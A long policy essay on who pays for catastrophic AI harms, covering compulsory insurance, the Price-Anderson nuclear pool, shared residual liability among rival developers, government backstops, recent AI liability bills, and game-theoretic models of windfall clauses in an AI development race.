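Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to punitive damages of this kind. They would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts may struggle to identify small harms associated with uninsurable ones. Courts' estimates of the larger risk would vary wildly from case to case. The resulting signal would be so unclear that the developer might prefer to spend its money on lawyers.

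The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard the estimates would be. A court could work out the repair bill from invoices, but it would then have to estimate the chance that similar agents would cause, say, a $1 trillion disaster. One jury might put the chance at 0.01% and add $100 million, while another might put it at 1% and add $10 billion. A developer that expects a penalty this large also has a strong reason to keep its near misses secret, so the proposal would need a law that makes developers report them.

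### Compulsory insurance

A law that requires developers to buy insurance solves two of the problems with voluntary cover. Developers that see no point in protecting strangers must buy it anyway, and the safest developer can't leave the pool when it discovers that it is safe. The law also removes a worry that insurers have in a voluntary market, which is that a customer they help become very safe may no longer want a policy.

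The design of the law matters a great deal. Trout compares one that he thinks would achieve little with one that he favours:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
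| Can a company use its own captive? | Yes | No |
| Likely seller | Several competing insurers | One mutual, or one association of insurers |

Trout expects that under the broad law, several insurers would compete for the new customers. They would study the technology only a little, sell cheap policies to gain market share, and adjust their prices as claims came in. That approach works for chatbots that mistakenly promise refunds, but insurers can't wait for several catastrophes to learn about the risk. If the law let insurers exclude catastrophes, they would certainly do so. The richest developers would meet their obligation through their own captive insurers, which wouldn't give them unwelcome assessments of their risks.

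The narrow law would force an insurer to study catastrophes in advance, because a single claim could cost it $2 billion. But insurers may not want the business. Companies typically pay 0.05% to 0.5% of the amount insured for cyber cover. Trout estimates 6% to 10% for AI catastrophes, so $300 million of cover would cost a developer $18 million to $30 million a year. He also expects that insurers would not offer much more than $500 million. A law that demanded $2 billion of cover and did nothing else could therefore make it illegal to develop advanced AI, because nobody would sell the policy.

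So the government would also have to act on the supply side. Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If they failed to agree, the government could create a joint underwriting association, through which insurers share a risk that none wants to cover alone, and force insurers to join. Developers would pay more to the association than to a mutual, and it would probably do less to prevent accidents. Trout wants governments to use the threat of an association to get developers to cooperate. The threat seems a good one because developers would dislike the association, but it would still do most of what the public needs.

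Banning captives stops even a company with plenty of money from insuring itself. Trout argues that if the largest developers could opt out in this way, smaller ones would have no pool to join. He also wants an outside insurer as much for its judgement as for its money, which is why $2 billion of cover could be useful against a disaster that costs hundreds of billions. Suppose one insurer covers five developers for $2 billion each, and each has a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. Halving that chance for all five would save the insurer $50 million a year on average. That would pay for an excellent team of inspectors, but not for the large research programmes that might make advanced AI much safer.

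Trout thinks there is only a modest danger that insurers would use their new position to lobby for weaker liability laws. Lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and a study of the changes American states made to accident law in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of the insurance industry's influence. He takes more seriously the worry that governments would leave safety to insurers and never develop their own expertise. He replies that private and public regulation can help each other, and that insurers have sometimes tested a safety measure and then lobbied for a law to require it, as they did with airbags.

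### How the nuclear pool works after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act is the best-developed example of compulsory sharing. Its first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each power plant, sold by American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as the only one writing this cover. A plant with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year, roughly 0.2% of the amount insured. The insurers inspect the plants and charge less for well-run ones.

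The second layer comes from the other reactor owners, who pay only after an accident. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm and private insurance pays the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, is $100 million each, so a company with ten reactors owes $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners can't be made to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate they would need a little over four years to pay, and some victims might have to wait.

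The two layers can provide about $15.5 billion for one accident. A 5% surcharge on the owners brings the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the companies' liability. Above that, Congress has to decide whether to pay more, and the law doesn't say where the money would come from. The public damage from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation at once, has exceeded $90 billion. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the limit would be $47.8 billion.

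After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to spend years proving whose fault it was. Supporters of the law say this gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay for the worst accidents it could cause. Both claims seem right. The second layer has never been used, since the most expensive accident so far, at Three Mile Island, cost the insurers only about $71 million.

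This pool solves the compliance problem of voluntary pools, because an owner can't avoid a call by resigning and needs a federal licence to run its reactor. But the calls give owners little reason to be careful, since the owner of a perfectly run reactor pays the same $100 million as everyone else. The law relies on inspectors and the regulator to make owners careful. A similar pool for AI would also have far fewer members. Five developers would each owe $1.9 billion to raise the same $9.5 billion.

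### Making rivals pay for a bankrupt developer

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes a pool designed to change how developers treat one another. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest. American states already have a similar system for insurance companies. When one goes bankrupt, the others contribute to pay its customers' claims.

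Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each rival is. Suppose a developer has an accident that does $100 billion of harm but can pay only $20 billion. Four rivals, A to D, together owe the remaining $80 billion. Suppose the chance of this accident is 1% a year, and a precaution would halve it.

| Rival | Share of the bill | Payment after the accident | Average yearly saving from the precaution |
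|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $32 billion | $160 million |
| B | 30% | $24 billion | $120 million |
| C | 20% | $16 billion | $80 million |
| D | 10% | $8 billion | $40 million |

Now suppose the precaution costs $300 million a year. It saves the developer only $100 million, because the developer can't lose more than $20 billion, so the developer would refuse to take it on its own. But the precaution saves the rivals a total of $400 million, so they could offer the developer $250 million to take it, and everybody would be better off. Together, the five companies now have the same financial interest in preventing the accident as society does.

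The law gives the rivals a reason to make a deal, but they still have to cooperate. The developer needs at least $200 million to change its mind, and even A saves only $160 million, so no single rival would pay for the whole precaution. Each would also like the others to pay. A deal seems achievable because there are only four rivals and a court can enforce their contracts.

Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, to share tools that make AI safer, and perhaps to form a mutual insurer to cover their new liability. He adds in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that this shifts some supervision from slow regulators to companies that understand the technology. The companies would still need to see what their rivals were doing, which could be the weakest part of the plan. Nuclear operators could watch one another because they had a shared inspectorate, backed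 by a regulator that could close a plant.

#### When the rivals start paying

Under the simplest rule, the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. This keeps moral hazard low, since the developer loses everything first. But Friedman worries about bankrupting a company that might be close to a safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might end up with someone more reckless. He therefore also considers making the rivals pay once a judgment exceeds a fixed sum, or letting an official decide when they pay.

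A lower threshold weakens the developer's reason to be careful. If the rivals started paying at $10 billion instead of $20 billion, the precaution in the example would save the developer $50 million a year instead of $100 million. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer would repay over time. He also argues that moral hazard may be useful here, because rivals that fear a reckless competitor will watch it more closely. This is better than leaving victims to bear the loss, but it works only if the watching changes the competitor's behaviour.

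#### The objections

The most obvious danger is collusion. Companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices, and A might support a precaution because it would delay a competitor's next model. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under American competition law, though he would add an explicit exemption to be sure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of the opposite danger, that fierce competition will lead developers to sacrifice safety for the next product. An exemption could cover shared tests and safety tools but not prices or release dates. This would leave out some useful agreements, such as a joint promise to delay a dangerous kind of model, but a regulator could approve those individually.

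It also seems unfair that careful developers should pay for careless ones. Friedman would charge safer companies less, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does when it insures banks' deposits. But he suggests estimating risk from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, which measure how big the developer is rather than how careful. If D spent $500 million on better safeguards and kept its models the same size, it would still owe $8 billion, and it could reduce that bill only by shrinking. A fairer formula would use inspection results, which would require somebody to have the power to inspect.

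New companies might be unable to join the scheme. A start-up worth $2 billion that took over D's 10% share would go bankrupt the first time a rival had this accident, and investors would know that in advance. A legislator could base the shares on revenue so that small companies paid little. Leaving small companies out of the scheme while still paying for their accidents would be riskier, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Trout, discussing strict liability in general, replies that a few companies will dominate AI anyway, which may be true but doesn't address the concerns of companies that hope to compete with them.

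Finally, the rivals may be short of money, because a catastrophe would probably make investors pull out of every AI company at once. If D could raise only $5 billion of the $8 billion it owed, someone else would have to cover the remaining $3 billion, and the bankruptcies could spread. A yearly limit on payments, like the one in the nuclear law, would help. Spread over ten years, D's share would be $800 million a year, which it might manage if people were still buying its products.

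No developer would volunteer for this arrangement, since none currently has to pay its rivals' victims. The arrangement also depends on the underlying law, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals need not worry about paying its victims.

### Why the government pays in the end

Few people would believe a government that announced it would never rescue an AI company or its victims. Suppose that after a catastrophe a rescue would cost $50 billion, and refusing one would cost the economy $300 billion. The government would then do better to pay, whatever it had said beforehand. Developers and their investors can foresee this, so they take more risk than they would if they believed the announcement.

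*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money, including lost economic output. About $56 billion of that was for lives and property destroyed, and researchers attribute most of the rest to fear, which changed how people travelled and spent. In a bad case, an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output.

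If the government is going to pay for an AI disaster anyway, it might as well charge developers for that guarantee. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay a fee each time they train a very large model. If a certain kind of model had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that did $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion. The fee would give a developer a reason to make the model safer or smaller before any accident, even if the developer could never pay for the disaster itself.

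Setting the fee is difficult because the developers know more than the government. Trout would survey a large group of experts, including some who work for the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts predicted. For example, if they predict that 20% of them will put the risk above 1% and 40% do, those 40% get the bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to be honest too.

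Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees low. Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own answers, so that understating the risk could lower its rivals' fees but not its own. Developers could all benefit by secretly agreeing to understate the risk, so he would fine them heavily for this and reward whistleblowers. He admits that the method needs more testing. A group of honest experts can also be wrong, especially about an event that has never happened.

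The fees could pay for safety research. Trout would let developers choose the projects, with the government adding more money when several of them support the same one. Under the formula he recommends, known as quadratic financing, a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million and the others give nothing, the project gets only $4 million. This rewards research that helps the whole industry, which developers have little reason to fund by themselves.

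#### The terrorism backstop

A government can also require insurers to offer cover and bear a large part of the loss in return for its help. Congress did both for terrorism insurance after insurers had withdrawn from the market following the 2001 attacks. Under the programme's 2019 renewal, each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest, until insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. An insurer with $5 billion of premiums and $4 billion of claims would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the other $3 billion, or $1.6 billion in total. The Treasury would pay the remaining $2.4 billion.

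The Treasury charges insurers nothing for this in advance, although it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. That is tolerable for terrorism, because the owner of an office block can do little to stop a hijacker, so free protection won't make him much more careless. It would suit AI poorly, because the company that benefits from the guarantee also decides how safe its models are. The early nuclear programme charged a fee for government protection, but based it only on the reactor's power. Trout points out that this could encourage an owner to build a smaller reactor but not to run it more carefully.

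*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses from AI while companies keep the profits. It finds far less scholarly support for schemes funded entirely by the state, except where governments are closely involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. A government that offers a backstop can reduce this danger by making developers pay the first losses and submit to inspections. Trout would also give the backstop an expiry date, or make private companies bear more of the risk over time, so that it doesn't last longer than needed.

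### Laws and bills in late 2026

Some new AI laws require companies to disclose information but say little about who pays after an accident. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes large developers report the risks of their models and the safeguards they use. Schwarcz and Wolff contrast it with SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed a year earlier, which dealt with liability for harm. An audit law also makes an outsider check what the company says. Both kinds of law can help an insurer judge a risk or show a victim what went wrong. But a developer that complied with both could still owe nothing after a disaster unless liability law made it pay.

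Ball (2025) suggests that developers could volunteer for private certification and, in exchange, get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, offered certified developers a similar legal defence. Weil and Arnold oppose such exchanges because a developer that is safe from lawsuits has little reason to take any precaution that the certificate doesn't require. OpenAI has supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would limit lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. This would remove much of the reason to insure against the accidents for which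 insurance is most needed.

Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* is his own draft of a federal statute, not a government bill. It would set up a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state rules, require openness from developers, and keep ordinary accident law to hold them accountable.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system to harm them. The EU has still strengthened its Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim has to show that it was defective but not that the maker was careless. It protects people rather than companies, so if a faulty AI system injures a worker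 and shuts down a factory, the worker can claim but the factory can't recover its lost profits under the directive.

The Future of Life Institute's model bills, which any American state could adopt, go furthest. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable if a model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or badly disrupted critical infrastructure. Its thresholds are close to those in the Illinois bill, but its effect is the opposite. Businesses that only use the model would face no liability under this law, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on to them. A companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), covers smaller harms too. It would apply product law to advanced models, and businesses that sell or use a defective model could share the liability.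 Developers would have to keep safety records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

The catastrophe bill would let victims collect the full amount from any developer that helped build the model, such as the one that released it or one that later made it more capable. Rivals that had nothing to do with the model would owe nothing, so the bill is much narrower than Friedman's proposal. It also doesn't cap liability or require developers to carry insurance. A developer that owed $500 billion would pay what it had and go bankrupt, and most of its victims' losses would remain unpaid.

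## When a developer gains by pledging its windfall

A developer that signs a windfall clause promises to give money away. It can still expect to be better off if the promise makes the race to build powerful AI safe enough, because no developer collects a windfall if the race ends in disaster.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the usual model of the race. Each developer has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Caution takes time, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

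A developer gets 1 if it wins and there is no disaster. Everybody gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to the developer as its own.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety just below s − 0.2. It would then get about s − 0.2, whereas letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It therefore leaves the leader alone if

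(1 − e)s ≥ s − lead, which means s ≤ lead/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so its safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to the 0.3 it gets by letting the leader win.

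Close races between bitter rivals are therefore the most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing developers' capabilities can reduce safety. With two developers, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, developers choose full safety if they know nobody's capability, including their own. If they know everybody's, average safety falls to 0.77, because developers in a close race can see that a small cut in safety would win it.

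### What a pledge changes

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add to this race a pledge that the winner will give away a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, d, measures how much less a developer values donated money than money it keeps. At d = 0.3, a donated dollar is worth 70 cents to a developer, whether it or a rival makes the donation.

The winner of a safe race then gets (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d), which simplifies to 1 − τd. The loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from what the winner keeps and τ(1 − d) from what it gives away. This has two effects on the race:

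- All payoffs shrink by a factor of 1 − τd.
- Enmity shrinks by a factor of (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose both developers pledge half the prize and d is 0.3. Payoffs fall to 85% of their old level, but enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. A developer leading by 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.40 to 0.68. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58, even though it gives away half of anything it wins.

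If both developers pledge everything, enmity falls to zero. Neither cares who wins, so neither has a reason to cut corners, and the race is completely safe. Each then gets 1 − d.

Bova and colleagues use two developers, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5 as their base case. Without a pledge, expected safety is 0.77. Each developer wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.58. A full pledge is better if 1 − d exceeds 0.58, so a developer gains by signing if d is below about 0.42.

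Part of this gain is unrelated to safety. In a race with no danger, each developer would expect 0.75, because it would have an even chance of getting 1 or 0.5. It would still sign a full pledge if d were below 0.25, because it would rather fund good causes for certain than take an even chance of a rival getting the money. If d is between 0.25 and 0.42, it signs only because the pledge prevents disasters.

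More rivals make the race more dangerous, so developers have less to lose by signing:

| Developers | Expected safety without a pledge | Expected payoff without a pledge | A full pledge pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With three or more developers, the limit is above an enmity of 0.5, so developers would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than the money go to the chosen causes.

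A designer can't change the number of rivals, but can probably lower d by giving signatories a say in where the money goes. If they have too much say, though, they might choose causes that mainly benefit themselves.

### Why nobody should be bound until everybody signs

A developer might do better still if its rival signed and it didn't. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the clause binds all the developers or none of them. Their base case shows why that matters. Suppose d is 0.3 and each developer must decide on its own whether to pledge everything. Solving the race for a one-sided pledge gives these expected payoffs:

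| | Rival pledges | Rival doesn't pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pledges | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Developer doesn't pledge | 0.73 | 0.58 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. A developer that refuses to pledge keeps the whole prize if it wins. It can also be safer when it leads, because a rival that must give its winnings away has less reason to overtake it. Both therefore refuse and get 0.58, when they would have got 0.70 if both had pledged.

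An assurance contract solves this by taking effect only if everyone signs. A developer that signs then gets 0.70, while one that refuses gets 0.58 because its refusal also cancels the other pledge. Signing first is also safe, since a developer loses nothing by signing if the others don't.

The agreement's weakness is that any developer can block it. In the model, all developers have the same values, but a single developer with a d of 0.8 would refuse to sign and release the others from their pledges. The contract also has to specify whose signatures are required, which is difficult if the next serious competitor is a foreign company or a start-up that doesn't exist yet. The contract could instead become binding once developers with, say, 90% of the industry's computing power have signed. That would make agreement easier, but a holdout could then benefit from the others' pledges.

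### After a leader emerges

Developers might also negotiate a clause after they know who is ahead. The leader then usually does best by pledging the smallest share of the prize that makes the race fully safe. With a lead of 0.2 and a d of 0.3, that share is 68%. Pledging it doubles the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.80 and raises the follower's too.

In general, such a leader can benefit from a pledge if d is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without one. Here the limit is 0.71, much higher than the 0.42 for developers that sign before they know their positions. The limit averages about 0.59 over all possible leads in the base case. Bova and colleagues conclude that an early pledge is credible because developers will rarely want to leave once they learn their positions.

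The average limit of 0.59 seems too optimistic. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead is already completely safe, so a pledge only costs it money. The leader is that far ahead in 56% of races in the base case. The average counts each of these races as having a limit of 0.5, even though the leader would lose by signing at any d above zero.

A full pledge signed early is even harder to keep. When d is 0.3, the pledge gives the leader 0.70, but a leader more than 0.35 ahead could get more alone. The leader would want to leave in 68% of races. The pledge therefore passes the joining test but often fails once the parties learn where they stand, and a court would have to hold the winner to it.

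### Developers that care only about themselves

At d = 1, a developer places no value on the money it gives away. The pledge then multiplies payoffs by 1 − τ but leaves enmity unchanged, since enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ) = 1. The developer loses money and safety doesn't improve. In the base case, pledging half the prize cuts a selfish developer's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.29. The pledge halves both what the developer gains by winning and what it would lose in a disaster, so it takes the same risks as before.

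In this model, then, a developer gains from a windfall clause only if it cares somewhat about the recipients. But this result depends on the assumption that whatever the loser gets from a rival's victory is a share of the profits the winner keeps, so a pledge shrinks the loser's payoff too. In reality the loser might still have a valuable business of its own, which the winner's pledge wouldn't reduce. The pledge would then narrow the gap between winning and losing even for selfish developers.

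A newer model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), has this feature. Three developers race through the period in which AI progresses from automating software work to outperforming human scientists. If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. In the main scenario, each developer puts half its computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize is worth only B, each puts in about 8%, and the chance falls to 49%.

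Suppose the three developers sign a clause that gives away two-thirds of the prize, and none of them cares about the recipients. Each developer's expected share if there is no catastrophe falls from 2B to 1.33B, but its chance of surviving to own that share rises from 25% to 51%. Gan's figures imply that, if the clause binds all three, each developer's expected payoff rises from about 0.48B to 0.64B after allowing for the longer wait.

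The pledge benefits a developer only because the race is assumed to be so dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe were 25%, the same pledge would cut each developer's stake by a third, and even eliminating all the danger wouldn't make up for that, because it would raise the chance of survival only from 75% to 100%. The 75% chance of catastrophe used here is an assumption taken from a scenario, while the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median at 5% to 10%. A selfish developer might sign, but only if it thought the race was very likely to destroy its business.

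Gan's results also support making the contract bind every developer. If one developer cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow down.

### Sharing with the rival instead

A selfish developer doesn't care about money that goes to strangers, but its rival does care about money it would receive. The race papers of Armstrong and Bova don't cover developers sharing the prize with each other, but their equations can be extended to do so.

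Without an agreement, two completely selfish developers with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 each expect a payoff of 0.29, and expected safety is 0.58. If they agree to split the prize equally, each gets half whoever wins, so neither has a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. The race becomes fully safe, and each expects 0.50. The payment works because it goes to the only party that could force the leader to hurry.

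The best arrangement for the developers depends on whom they care about:

| Developers' values | No agreement | Full pledge to outsiders | Equal split with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care somewhat about both (e = 0.5, d = 0.3) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Care about outsiders but not the rival (e = 1, d = 0.3) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Care about neither (e = 1, d = 1) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 |

Outsiders benefit from the safer race in either case, but they get none of the money if the developers split it equally among themselves. An equal split therefore does not compensate a worker who has lost his job to AI.

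An equal split between selfish developers can also break down once one of them takes the lead. A leader that is 0.7 ahead can expect 0.70 on its own, so it would rather withdraw than accept 0.50. The same is true whenever the leader is more than 0.5 ahead, which again happens in 56% of races.

A smaller share can keep that leader in. If it offers the follower 23% of the prize, the follower has just enough reason not to overtake, even when the leader is fully safe. The leader then expects 0.77 instead of 0.70, and the follower gets 0.23 instead of nothing. The share needed is

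(1 − lead)/(2 − lead),

and every leader less than 1 ahead gains by offering it. A leader further ahead than that, which happens in a quarter of races, is fully safe without any deal. Developers could therefore agree in advance that the follower's share will shrink as the lead grows. Each would still expect 0.50 when it signed, and the leader would have much less reason to leave. The hard part would be agreeing on how to measure the lead.

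Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also finds that sharing with a rival can stop a race. Tan calls this a windfall clause, although the money goes to the rival, not outsiders. In this model, each developer decides whether to deploy a powerful AI before its rival does. A disaster would hurt both equally, whichever of them caused it, so its size doesn't affect which of them would rather go first.

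For example, suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each developer $10 trillion. If the loser gets nothing, a developer rushes to deploy once the AI is worth about $111 billion. But deployment doesn't cover the developer's own costs, including its expected losses from disaster, until the AI is worth about $1.2 trillion. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize delays the rush only until the AI is worth about $222 billion. The loser's share has to be nearly 48% for the developer to wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two developers combined, at about $2.3 trillion.

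Small shares help more in the race model. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises expected safety from 0.58 to 0.70 when the two developers are selfish. Across the models, a split close to half does the most good, but a developer with a large lead would most want to avoid that split.

### The stakes that AI companies already own

Some AI companies already own part of a rival and so share in its success. Microsoft has listed OpenAI as a competitor since 2024. In October 2025 it disclosed a 27% stake in OpenAI, and that stake was then worth $135 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. By the following spring the stake was worth about $230 billion, and trend's *OpenAI beendet exklusive Partnerschaft mit Microsoft* adds that Microsoft will receive 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030.

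Amazon, which has also invested in Anthropic, agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI in early 2026, although $35 billion of that depends on conditions (Verdict's *OpenAI raises $110bn from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank ahead of IPO*). Ownership percentages change as OpenAI sells new shares. OpenAI reportedly raised about $11 billion more in November 2026 at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Bloomberg, cited in SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*), so Microsoft's share may now be a little below 27%.

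Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes such investments as hedges on the big technology companies' own AI work. Self-interest alone was enough reason to make them. They are also harder to back out of than a promise, because Microsoft already owns its shares and OpenAI can't simply take them back if it pulls ahead.

But ownership in only one direction raises safety much less than an equal split does. Suppose one of the two selfish developers owns 27% of the other. When the part-owned developer leads by 0.2, its safety rises from 0.20 to 0.27, because its rival would lose something by overtaking it. When the rival leads, nothing changes. Expected safety rises only from 0.58 to 0.63. The closest competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, also don't own shares in each other. A company such as Amazon, which has money in both, might prefer them to slow down, but Siegler notes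 that these investors don't have control.

Competition law makes it difficult for rivals to share much more of their profits. Suppose Google and OpenAI split their profits equally, and Google could win a customer worth $10 million a year from OpenAI by cutting its price. Google would gain $5 million from the new sale and lose its $5 million share of OpenAI's old one, so it would have no reason to cut the price. Customers would pay more, which is why American law forbids a company to buy shares in a rival if the purchase may substantially reduce competition.

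Gan points out that US guidance is more lenient towards joint research and standard-setting, where officials weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. That could help developers that agree on safety standards or the pace of research, but a profit split looks much more like an agreement on prices. Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by splitting only profits above a very high level, such as $500 billion a year, so that they still compete for ordinary customers. A pledge to outsiders should raise fewer objections, because neither company earns anything from the other's sales.

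### How much depends on the assumptions

In the race model, each developer chooses its safety once, but real developers can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. The companies race if the risk is low, and the leader holds back without any pledge if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

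Suppose racing would increase both companies' profits by 20% a year, and keeping pace with safety research would increase them by 10%. If the companies were level with each other and with the safety research, they would do better to keep pace if racing carried a risk equivalent to more than a 10% chance of disaster each year. Developers gain most from signing a windfall clause when the race is most dangerous, but in that case they might slow down without one. A clause could be more useful at intermediate levels of risk, where it might be enough to make the companies slow down.

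Fudenberg and Koh's result also conflicts with Tan's claim that a bigger disaster doesn't discourage anyone. Tan looks at the last moment of a race, when a developer that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that holds back can see whether its rival does the same. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their newest systems for a while, so Tan's account may be more accurate if developers keep their best models secret.

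*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that two equally matched countries would both prefer pausing to racing if the winner's advantage were small enough. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of that advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity. A country that races has a safety of 0.85, so it expects only 0.85 even if it is certain to win. If both countries pause, each expects 1 − W/2, which is more than 0.85 when W is below 0.3. Sharing the prize would reduce W, which suggests that a large enough share could make a pause self-enforcing.

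All these results assume that a disaster hurts every developer. That assumption fits a catastrophe that kills everyone, or one that leads governments to ban advanced AI. Other models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), put the risk on the careless developer alone. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that cuts corners earns 2.4 a round instead of 1.0 if its rival is careful, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival isn't. At the end it may lose everything it has earned, but its rival keeps its own earnings. A selfish developer in such a race has no reason to pay for a rival's safety unless it owns part of the rival. Real accidents probably fall between these two cases, since one company's disaster would damage trust in the others without necessarily ruining them.

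The race model also assumes that the follower can see how careful the leader is, although skipped safety tests are hard to detect. This matters less with a full pledge or an equal split, because a developer that gets the same whoever wins has nothing to gain by secretly skipping tests. Developers that pledge less still have some incentive to skip them, so they need more inspection.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a pledge doesn't affect how much developers can invest. The model fixes capability, so a developer that will give away its entire prize competes just as well as one that will keep it. In the base case, shareholders receive 39% of the prize on average without a pledge, and nothing with a full one. Directors who value donations at 70 cents on the dollar would still think the company was better off with the pledge, but a shareholder who cares only about money would not.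 Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion are presumably counting on some of the windfall. Pledging only the most extreme profits would upset them less, but it would also leave developers with more to race for.

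## Keeping a windfall pledge once the money arrives

A developer that gained by signing a windfall clause may still want to avoid paying when the money is due. Whether it pays depends on the clause's terms and on who can enforce them.

### The original design

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a windfall against the world economy, so that a clause signed today would still make sense after decades of fast growth. Profits before tax count as a windfall once they exceed 1% of world output for the year. Small payments start at 0.1%, and the rate then rises in bands, much like an income tax:

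| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

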